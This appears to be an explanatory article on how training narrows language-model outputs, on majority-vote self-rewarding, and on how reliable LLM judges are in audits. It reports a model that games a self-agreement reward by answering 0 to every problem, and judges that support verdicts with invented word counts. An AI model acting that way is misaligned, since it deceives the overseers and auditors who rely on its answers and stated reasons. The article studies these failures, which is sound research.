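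Training of this kind concentrates the answers but does not change the mix of reasons behind each answer. In the earlier loan example, suppose the starting model approves in only half its runs but still cites the four reasons equally often when it does. If 60% of raters prefer approval and judge only the recommendation, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ approves in 98% of runs and cites each reason in a quarter of its approvals, as before. The entropy of the answer falls from 1 bit to about 0.12 bits, while the entropy of the reasons behind an approval stays at 2 bits.

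Reasoning narrows along with the answers when training also acts on the reasoning. Raters may read the whole response and prefer one style of argument. Fine-tuning usually trains the model to imitate complete solutions, including the steps. If a developer trains for long enough without a KL penalty, one correct solution can displace the others even when they all end in the same answer.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 worked mathematics problems. During this training, Gemma-2-2B's answers and reasoning became less varied at the same time.

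They studied the cost of this with two measures. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt at a problem gives the right answer. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts does. If $\rho$ is the pass@1 for a given problem, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

and researchers average the result over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 kept rising during fine-tuning, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Further reinforcement learning improved pass@1 again but did not reliably restore pass@k.

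Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@4. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is about 94%. If it always solves 60% of the problems after training and never solves the rest, both measures are 60%. Dang and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern, in which pass@1 for individual problems moved towards 0 or 1.

The change removes a warning sign for auditors. Runs of the earlier model disagree with one another, which suggests that its answers are unreliable. If the later model also settles on one wrong answer for each problem it cannot solve, its runs agree on every problem, and the agreement rate no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

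A model can retain rare answers that repeated sampling seldom finds. For Gemma, the best pass@4 with ordinary sampling was 0.67. Dang and colleagues estimated that trying the four most likely distinct answers would have raised it to 0.83. Many of the ordinary samples repeated an answer the model had already given.

Researchers disagree about how common the fall in pass@k is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe it as frequent when the reward comes from an automatic check. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models and found no consistent fall. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose with pass@1. Dang and colleagues also found a weaker effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose pass@k rose more slowly but did not drop.

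Output can collapse even as pass@k rises, because a gain in accuracy can outweigh a loss of variety. The results in *A Sober Look* are good evidence that the training did not generally reduce the chance of solving a problem in five or ten attempts. They are weaker evidence about whether the answers or the reasoning became more uniform.

### Where concentration is an improvement

When a question has one right answer, developers want the answers to concentrate. Some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost consisted of mistakes, and the share depended heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct responses. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, so nearly all the lost variety there had come from errors. The loss that remained was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for a test of following formatting instructions.

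Disagreement among raters can also be noise. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. When it is, amplifying the majority preference cancels individual mistakes, as a vote does. In the same researchers' mathematics tests, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while varied attempts helped on hard ones, where the most likely approach often failed.

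This defence is weaker when the favoured answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tested all their models on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For every model, the majority answer from 16 responses was less accurate than a single response at temperature zero, because the models tended to converge on the misconception. The defence barely applies to contested questions, where there is no error to remove and concentration leaves out views that people hold.

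### Ways to keep more variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it does not undo the training. It flattens the probabilities at every token, even where only one token makes sense. When Slocum and colleagues raised a DPO model's temperature to 1.4, its stories became more varied but also contained many non-words. Dang and colleagues found that a higher temperature improved pass@k but lowered pass@1.

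Slocum and colleagues instead changed the training objective. The standard KL penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and rewards variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, $\alpha$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, and setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the standard method. In the 60% example, $\alpha = 0.2$ would lower the majority answer's share from 98% to about 88%, and $\alpha = 1$ would reproduce the raters' 60%. Intermediate values worked best in practice, because quality declined when $\alpha$ was high. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts, the method outperformed standard DPO by 10%.

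Other methods adjust the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good responses that the starting model rarely gives. By the ratio formula, two good responses $a$ and $b$ become equally likely if the rarer one, $b$, receives an extra $\beta\ln(\pi_0(a)/\pi_0(b))$. For a nine-to-one imbalance and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is only about 0.22. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current batch of samples. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the common answer and 4 for the rare one. In a simple grid task with several equally good destinations, this reduced the distance to the ideal spread from 0.028 to 0.003. Because this method counts outcomes, it can spread out the answers without making the reasons behind any one of them more stable.

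Researchers have also tried changing the penalty. The usual "reverse" KL averages over the trained model's responses, so it rises little when that model stops giving a response that the starting model gave. "Forward" KL averages over the starting model's responses and penalises such omissions heavily. Li and colleagues argue that developers have neglected such alternatives, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies a similar idea within each group of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that a forward penalty can still lead to a concentrated policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL in mathematics tests on a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed.

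Two remedies draw on what the model could do earlier in training. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late version of the same model. The combined model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one, though they tested this only on fairly small models. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a strong KL penalty with replay, in which the model continues to train on correct solutions it found earlier. On a mathematics task, the penalty scored higher than replay on diversity (0.099 against 0.039) but much lower on pass@8 (0.207 against 0.816). On a meal-planning task called PantryPlan, the penalty did better on both measures, because the starting model's answers were already very varied and staying close to it preserved that useful variety.

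## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In the training described so far, the reward came from people comparing the model's responses or from a program checking them against a known answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning for questions that have no answer key. This method rewards the model for agreement among its own answers, so the agreement rate can rise whether or not the answers improve.

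### How the method works

For each question, the training repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the model and extract their final answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model's weights so that the rewarded responses become more likely.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without its answers, then measured accuracy on the same test. For each question, they sampled 64 responses for the vote and trained on 32 of them. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly.

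These gains are surprising because the majority answer was often wrong. On AIME 2024 it was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes were scattered, and a wrong answer that differs from the wrong majority still correctly earns 0.

Suppose that 3 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 12 give various wrong answers. The 12 receive the right reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the three that share a wrong answer. The protection also disappears as the answers concentrate. If all 16 responses give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

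### Science problems that ended in 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested majority-vote rewards on several small models. They trained one of them, the general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, on physics, chemistry and biology problems. By update 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to unrelated problems. The paper includes two examples.

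The first problem is to make a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348, using 100 g of water. In its reasoning, the model multiplies 0.2 moles of sucrose by 342 g per mole and correctly gets 68.4 g, but it gives 0 as its final answer.

In the second, a constant torque $\tau_0$ drives a wheel and friction slows it. The friction torque is $k\omega$, where $\omega$ is the speed, so the wheel stops accelerating when $\omega = \tau_0/k$. Again, the reasoning contains this result but the final answer is 0.

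Every response the model gave to these problems ended in 0, so both examples earned the full reward. An auditor who repeated either question would have measured 100% agreement, but reading a single reasoning trace would have shown that the answer contradicted the working.

The training used 1,024 problems, with 64 in each update. For every problem, the model wrote 16 responses at a temperature of 1. All 16 counted in the vote, and the first eight were used for the update. Before training, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The model could therefore solve every training problem at least occasionally before it learned to answer 0.

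Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Rahman and colleagues report that their experiments ran for 496 updates, which would have been just too short to show the collapse. By update 846, Qwen2.5-3B had gone through the problems about 53 times.

Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with majority-vote rewards, and the failures took different forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward jumped on the science problems before its performance declined, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became less accurate at mathematics as its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues do not report what share of problems ended in 0, so the two examples show that this failure can happen, but not how often.

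### From a 9-to-7 split to full agreement

Suppose 16 runs on one question split 9 to 7 between answers A and B. The nine A runs get a reward of 1 and the seven B runs get 0, so the average is 0.5625. Both studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward with the average of its group. The A rewards are 0.4375 above the average and the B rewards are 0.5625 below it, so the update makes A more likely and B less likely, even if A's two-vote lead came from chance.

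Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give a formula for the size of the change. They consider answers that are single tokens, each with its own score. In the simplest version, one update changes the score of answer $a$ by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\frac{N_a}{G}\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[a = L] - f\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N_a$ is the number of votes for $a$, and $G$ is the number of runs. The bracketed indicator is 1 for the leading answer $L$ and 0 for any other, and $f$ is the leader's share of the votes. With two answers, the gap between their scores grows by $2\eta f(1-f)$. At 9 to 7 that is $0.49\eta$. If the model gave A with a probability of 56% and the step size were 1, which is far larger than in real training, a single update would raise A to 68%.

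The next table tracks the question as A's lead over B grows. The last column gives the probability that B wins at least nine of the next 16 votes, assuming the model's probabilities match the current split.

| Votes for A and B | Growth of the gap | Chance that B wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 0.49η | 22% |
| 12 and 4 | 0.38η | 0.7% |
| 15 and 1 | 0.12η | under 0.0001% |
| 16 and 0 | 0 | 0% |

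When 9 of 16 runs answer A and 7 answer B, B could still win the next vote and take over the reward, but at 12 to 4 this is unlikely. Once all the runs answer A, each gets a reward of 1, which is also the average. A method that learns from differences in reward then can't correct the answer, even if A is wrong.

The KL penalty barely pulls the model back towards its starting point, because Rahman and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by $e^{1000}$, according to the formula for the best policy in the previous section.

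### Why one answer works for every question

If 12 of 16 runs reach 68.4 g in the sucrose problem and the others make mistakes, the average reward is 0.75. A model that always answers 0 earns 1 on this and every other problem. A model that solved every problem correctly in every run would also earn 1, but it would have to complete each calculation without a mistake, while answering 0 needs no calculation.

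Any fixed answer would earn the same reward. The model may have settled on 0 because it is a common answer to science problems, though Rahman and colleagues did not test this. The model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that favours 0 on one question can favour it on others. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Ding that found answers to different questions collapsing together in this way.

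The correct working could survive because the reward depended only on the final answer, as in the loan example.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. They also state a proposition about a single question. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model is most likely to give. If the training rewards the majority answer, the probability of $y^*$ approaches 1 as training continues. If $y^*$ is wrong, the model earns the full reward for a wrong answer. (They call this "model collapse", though not in the usual sense.)

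Real training does not always follow this proposition. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, a model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority votes. That could not have happened if the model had settled on its original majority answer to each question. The model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from one can change its majority answer to another, sometimes for the better.

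### When a wrong majority locks in

Chance can also overturn the original favourite. Hwang and colleagues show that when two answers start close together, the noise in the first few votes largely decides which one wins. For small steps and answers with separate scores, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

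where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two scores, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise of the votes. In one simulated example with eight runs per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Smaller steps reduce the role of chance, but this only helps if the initial favourite is right.

Hwang and colleagues treat a question as locked when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and continued some of the training for 300 steps. Of the 1,792 questions that locked, none later changed its winning answer. Two copies of the same model could therefore lock into different answers to the same question, and an auditor would still find high agreement among each copy's repeated answers.

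*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics tests, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first and then lost accuracy, while only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved. Most of the overall gain came from more reliable answers to problems the models could already solve.

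The damage depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of 500 mathematics test problems, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the average score did not show the losses. These results seem less favourable than those of Zuo and colleagues, whose largest gains came from other models, including some specialised in mathematics.

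Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as an early warning that needs no answer key. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. The rate is high while samples are split among several answers and falls as they converge on one, usually before accuracy drops. For Llama on the 500 problems, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell.

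A falling flip rate does not show whether the majority answer is right, because a correct majority also stops changing. If a wrong answer dominates from the start, there may be no flips to detect.

### Preventing wrong majorities

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate in a method called TTRL-Guard, which changes the training in three ways:

- It reduces the reward while the majority answer is unstable.
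- It gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the flip rate is high. In the 9-to-7 example, B would qualify.
- It randomly skips updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates.

On four mathematics tests, TTRL-Guard raised Llama's average accuracy from 24.1% with the original method to 29.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%. A rival method, SCOPE, did slightly better on Llama, at 29.6%. TTRL-Guard also reduced the share of problems on which Llama got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%.

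Zhang and colleagues instead base the reward on the reasoning. Their method, CoVo, divides each trace into steps and, after each one, measures how likely the model is to give each of the sampled final answers. A response gets a higher reward if its own final answer is the most likely after most steps, and if any steps where another answer is more likely come early. On a test of general knowledge, the final answers of correct responses were the most likely after 82% of steps on average, compared with 24% for incorrect responses.

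CoVo would probably penalise a response that derives 68.4 g and then answers 0, if another response still answers 68.4. If every response answers 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, so every step counts as consistent. The method can therefore help prevent a full collapse, but it cannot detect one that has already happened. Its accuracy gains over majority voting were also small. On the 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo and 67.8% with majority voting, a difference of two problems.

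Rahman and colleagues had some success by preparing the model before reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning traces. The model then improved when trained with majority-vote rewards. It did not improve when they had fine-tuned it on the same problems without the traces. They attribute the difference to the reasoning of the model fine-tuned on traces, which another model judged to support the final answer more often.

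### How ordinary deployment differs

The collapse requires someone to turn the votes into rewards and update the model, although the phrase "test-time" may suggest that simply using the model is enough. In ordinary deployment, the weights stay fixed between calls, so a model that favours A over B by 9 to 7 will continue to do so however often an auditor asks. Taking a majority vote only to choose an answer does not change the weights either.

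This case therefore matters to an audit when a developer has trained a model on its own agreement, or when an operator keeps updating it on users' questions. Zuo and colleagues suggest extending their method to a continuous stream of new data. In such a system, the agreement rate could rise from one audit to the next while accuracy fell.

An auditor could catch the "answer 0" failure by comparing final answers across different questions, since unrelated problems should rarely have the same answer. This comparison would miss a model that has settled on a different wrong answer for each question. To detect that, the auditor would need to include some questions with known answers or check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

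## Model judges in a compliance audit

The model that answered 0 to every science problem had been trained in an unusual way. Ordinary commercial models can also repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it, especially when the final answer is only yes or no. This matters to companies that use one language model, known as a judge, to check whether another has followed its instructions. A judge can check far more outputs than a person could read, and it can write a reason next to each verdict for an auditor to inspect later.

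*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measures how stable those verdicts and reasons are. Shergadwala works at Workday, which sells human-resources software, and based the tests on two typical applications. One turns notes about an employee into a performance review of up to 200 words. The other uses a person's work history and goals to write a "career vision statement" of up to 500 words.

### Ninety runs for every output

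Gemini 3 Pro invented 80 employee profiles, 50 for the reviews and 30 for the career statements. Four models then each wrote a response to every profile, producing 320 outputs. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Each model also judged all 320 outputs, including its own.

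Each application had a checklist of eight "objective" questions, such as whether the review stays within 200 words, and seven "subjective" ones, such as whether the tone is motivational. For every question, the judges wrote a brief justification followed by "Yes" or "No".

Each judge assessed every output 90 times at temperature zero, in groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs. This makes 28,800 assessments per judge and 115,200 in total.

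The verdicts hardly varied. Average agreement was 99.88% on the objective questions about reviews and 99.30% on those about career statements. On the subjective questions it was 99.98% and 99.99%, respectively. The main exception was the 8-billion-parameter judge, whose agreement fell to 88.6% on whether the first sentence of a review contained both the employee's name and the review period.

### How the study measured reasoning stability

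Shergadwala compared the justifications separately for each combination of output, judge and question. The procedure had three steps:

1. Extract the core of each justification. For a word limit this is the number the judge cited, for an exact-wording check it is the quoted text, and for a judgement of tone it is the assertion itself without punctuation or common words.
2. Convert each extract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the extracts that lie very close together.
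3. Divide the size of the largest group by the number of runs.

In symbols, reasoning stability is

$$R_{\text{stab}} = \frac{|C_{\text{largest}}|}{N} \times 100$$

where $|C_{\text{largest}}|$ is the number of runs in the largest group and $N$ is the total number of runs. If 30 of 90 runs say that a review has 155 words and no other figure appears as often, the score is 33%. This is an agreement rate for reasons, and Shergadwala averaged it over all the outputs and judges. The table compares it with verdict agreement for nine of the 30 questions.

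| Question | Verdict agreement | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 99.57% | 19% |
| Career statement has at most 500 words | 99.99% | 30% |
| Career statement feels action-oriented | 100% | 35% |
| Review avoids absolute terms | 100% | 47% |
| Review contains exactly the two required headings | 100% | 72% |
| Review avoids corporate jargon | 100% | 76% |
| Headline works as a punchy slogan | 99.95% | 83% |
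| Career statement names at least two listed skills | 100% | 92% |
| Review quotes at least two project examples | 100% | 96% |

Scores on the subjective questions ranged from 35% to 83%, while most checks for a named item in the text scored above 90%. The judges could copy such an item directly, so they had little else to cite.

Word counts scored lowest. The judges processed tokens rather than words and had no tool for counting, so their justifications cited different totals for the same text across runs.

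These scores tend to be higher when there are fewer runs. The score for the 200-word limit was 33% in the group of five runs, 21% in the group of 30 and 19% over all 90. If five runs cite five different counts, the largest group contains one run, so the score is still 20%. With 90 runs, the minimum is about 1%. An auditor who repeats a prompt only a few times will therefore tend to overestimate how stable the reasons are.

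### Why different counts give the same verdict

A judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in another will pass the review both times, because both counts are below the 200-word limit. The judge can only answer pass or fail, so many different counts lead to the same answer.

Suppose a judge's counts for one text vary around an average $m$ with a standard deviation $s$, and follow a normal distribution. For a word limit $L$, the probability of a "yes" is approximately

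$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The next table uses a limit of 200 and a standard deviation of 10 words.

| Average count | Share of runs that say "yes" | Share of runs that give the most common count |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 99.9% | 4% |
| 180 | 97.7% | 4% |
| 190 | 84% | 4% |
| 200 | 50% | 4% |

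The judge counts equally badly in every row, and the agreement rate rises only because the distance from the limit does. An auditor who sees 99.9% agreement can conclude that this judge's counts are usually well below 200, but not that they are accurate.

The same effect can make a wrong verdict stable. If a review has 210 words but the judge's counts average 180 with a standard deviation of 8, the review will pass in about 99% of runs. Shergadwala considers this more dangerous than verdicts that change from run to run, because those would prompt someone to look more closely. A consistent "yes" with an invented count could let a non-compliant review through and leave a false explanation in the records.

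Questions that require only one example work in a similar way. A judge might call a career statement action-oriented in one run because it contains "transform" and in another because it contains "lead". Either verb would support a "yes".

These two kinds of variation differ in whether the conflicting justifications can all be true. The statement can contain both verbs, so both justifications can be true. A review cannot have both 185 and 192 words under the same counting rule, so at least one of those justifications is false. If the procedure extracted the figures correctly, a score of 19% means that on average at most 19% of runs cited the right count. The 35% for action-oriented language doesn't limit how many runs were right, because every run could have cited a real example.

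### What the stability scores leave open

Shergadwala measured consistency but did not check whether the verdicts were correct. A short program could have counted the words in all 320 outputs and shown how often the judges passed a text that was too long. Without that comparison, the study shows that most of the word counts the judges cited were wrong, but not how many of their verdicts were wrong.

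The performance-review application had instructions to focus on observable behaviour "rather than personality traits". One checklist question is whether the summary accounts for personality traits, and the scoring treats every "yes" as compliance. The judges agreed on this question in 100% of runs, even though a "yes" could reward what the instructions discouraged.

Shergadwala also grouped reasons very strictly, setting the threshold so that 155 and 156 would fall into different groups and then using the same threshold for prose. Two sentences that give the same reason in different words could easily count as two reasons. Shergadwala suggests that this happened with the required headings, where some justifications listed the headings and others said that all of them were present. The figures for tone and style may therefore reflect wording as much as reasoning. The word-count figures are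 more trustworthy, because justifications that give different numbers make different claims, however the judge words them.

A high score can also be misleading. The score for avoiding corporate jargon was 76%, and Shergadwala notes that the justifications tended to be broad assertions. A judge that writes "the review avoids corporate jargon" in every run would score 100%, even though this reason only restates the question and contains no evidence.

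Shergadwala describes the judges as reaching a verdict first and then inventing numbers to support it. The output format required the justification before the verdict, so the order of the text does not support this description. The description could still be correct, because a model's written reasons need not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

The set-up limits how far the results apply. The judges ran at temperature zero, which favours agreement. They also date from 2024 and 2025, and the one with the least stable verdicts was very small. A newer judge that counts words with a program would probably not reproduce the 19% result.

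Shergadwala recommends using code for anything a program can verify, such as word limits, file formats and exact quotations, and keeping model judges for tone and meaning. The word-count results strongly support using code for such checks, but there is less support for relying on model judges for tone and meaning. Shergadwala concludes that the judges' reasoning was robust on subjective style questions, but nine of the 14 scores were below 60%. Rewording probably lowered the scores, so the true figures could be considerably higher, but the study cannot show by how much.

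### Correcting for agreement by chance

High agreement can also arise without any judgement at all. Two judges that ignored the text and randomly said "yes" 99.5% of the time would agree on about 99% of outputs. Statisticians try to allow for this with chance-corrected agreement, which often has the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected.

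Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in how they calculate $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa uses the probability that two judges would match if each gave "yes" and "no" at random in its usual proportions. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two judges or runs. For a yes/no question, AC1 uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of "yes" verdicts.

Suppose two runs of a judge assess 1,000 outputs. Both say "yes" to 990 of them. On five outputs only the first run says "no", and on another five only the second does. They never both say "no", so the observed agreement is 0.99 and each run says "yes" 99.5% of the time. For kappa, the expected agreement is

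$$P_e = 0.995^2 + 0.005^2 = 0.99005$$

and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.99 - 0.99005}{1 - 0.99005} \approx -0.005$$

For AC1, the expected agreement is $2 \times 0.995 \times 0.005 = 0.00995$, which gives

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.99 - 0.00995}{1 - 0.00995} \approx 0.99$$

Kappa shows no agreement beyond chance, while AC1 shows almost perfect agreement on the same verdicts. This is the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high raw agreement because nearly all the verdicts fall into one category.

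The table adds two other sets of 1,000 outputs. All three have ten disagreements, split evenly.

| Both say "yes" | Both say "no" | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 | −0.005 | 0.99 |
| 980 | 10 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 495 | 495 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the second run repeats none of the first run's five rejections. In the second row, it repeats 10 of 15. This difference would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for violations. Kappa rises from about zero to 0.66, while raw agreement and AC1 barely change.

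### Two readings of a low kappa

Shergadwala's results include a clear case of the paradox. One question asked whether the headline of a career statement contained an active verb describing a future state. Raw agreement was 99.80% and AC1 was 0.996, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.523. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact of the skewed verdicts and prefers AC1.

The kappa of 0.523 is hard to interpret because it is an average over the 16 combinations of a judge and a model that wrote the outputs. When every verdict in a combination is the same, kappa becomes zero divided by zero, and Shergadwala set it to 1.0. A single "no" among 2,700 otherwise unanimous verdicts on the 30 career statements would lower a combination's kappa from 1.0 to about zero. Eight unanimous combinations and eight with a stray "no" would therefore average about 0.5, close to the reported figure. The average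 also fell from 0.874 with five runs to 0.523 with 90, as one would expect if more runs produced more stray verdicts.

There is a good case for Shergadwala's reading. If almost every headline contains a suitable verb, an excellent judge will say "yes" almost every time, and a few slips will pull kappa towards zero even though the judge is reliable. Skewed verdicts are also common in safety tests, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study, reports raw agreement beside kappa.

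A low kappa can also reflect a gap in the data. The first row of the table could come from an excellent judge with almost no violations to find, or from a judge that outputs "yes" by default regardless of the text. Kappa is near zero in both cases because the outputs contain too few agreed violations to tell the two judges apart. These runs therefore don't establish whether the judge is good or bad.

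An older study of human judges illustrates both causes of skew. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The researchers considered this skew genuine, since most trials do randomise individuals. But the evaluators also classified most trials as having a "parallel" design, partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise rarer designs. For that classification, AC1 was still 0.78, while kappa was 0.23.

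Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers might always do well to use AC1. Their second example seems to weaken this conclusion, because the evaluators' habit of choosing the familiar category helped produce the high score. A model judge that defaults to "yes" would raise the score in the same way. Their kappa of 0.04 also had a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1, so it was very little evidence of poor agreement.

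Statisticians still disagree about which measure to use. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the debate and cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites Vach and Gerke, who argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa, so switching to it does not fix kappa's problems. Each statistic calculates expected agreement from a different assumption about how judges behave when they are not really agreeing.

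The verbal labels add to the confusion. Landis and Koch called a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they admitted the boundaries were arbitrary. Shergadwala applies these labels to AC1, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this inappropriate because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. In the example with 990 joint approvals, AC1 would be labelled "almost perfect" although the two runs never agreed on a violation.

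### Judges that change their verdicts

Other judges are much less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better on each of 29 tasks, including writing, coding and ethics. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and could declare a tie. The flip rate, which is one minus the agreement rate, averaged 13.6%, so about one verdict in seven differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task.

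The results varied widely around the average. In 25 of the 58 combinations of judge and task, all 50 verdicts were the same. In 16 others, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Agreement was lowest on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, appeared in only 44% of runs.

Temperature explains part of the difference from the human-resources study. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, still above Shergadwala's averages of less than 1%.

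The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When two responses are this close, a small change in the assessment can reverse the verdict, as it can for a review of almost exactly 200 words.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) directly supports this explanation. It tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a marking criterion. Over five runs on a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once. The answers affected all had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

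Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so the prompts were not identical. Some flips, including those at temperature zero, may have come from a preference for whichever response appeared first. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured response A on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first response. But GPT-4o-mini had also written one response in each pair, and Yagubyan accepts that a preference for its own work may partly explain the result. In the main comparison, the judges were told to return only a label, so the study contains no reasons to compare.

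Stronger judges are still inconsistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' responses to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reran 82 verdicts by another judge, Luna, and 71 stayed the same.

A stable overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of verdicts on individual prompts changed when the researchers repeated an identical test, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because the changes largely cancelled out. A company could rely on the overall score to choose between two models, but an employee whose review failed a check would have less reason to trust that verdict.

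A majority vote over repeated runs is more stable than a single verdict. In simulations based on Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. On the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 runs were not enough. These simulations compare each vote with the same judge's own majority, which may be wrong. Voting also doesn't remove the effects of the choice of judge or the prompt's wording. Yagubyan found that the two judges' majorities differed on seven of the 29 tasks, and that rewording the prompt changed the majority in five of 20 cases.

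## Repeating a prompt at temperature zero

Some of the model judges changed their verdicts even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most likely token. Much of this variation comes from rounding in the provider's computers, so it is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Agreement at temperature zero also gives little indication of how often users will see the same answer.

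### Why hosted models still vary

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

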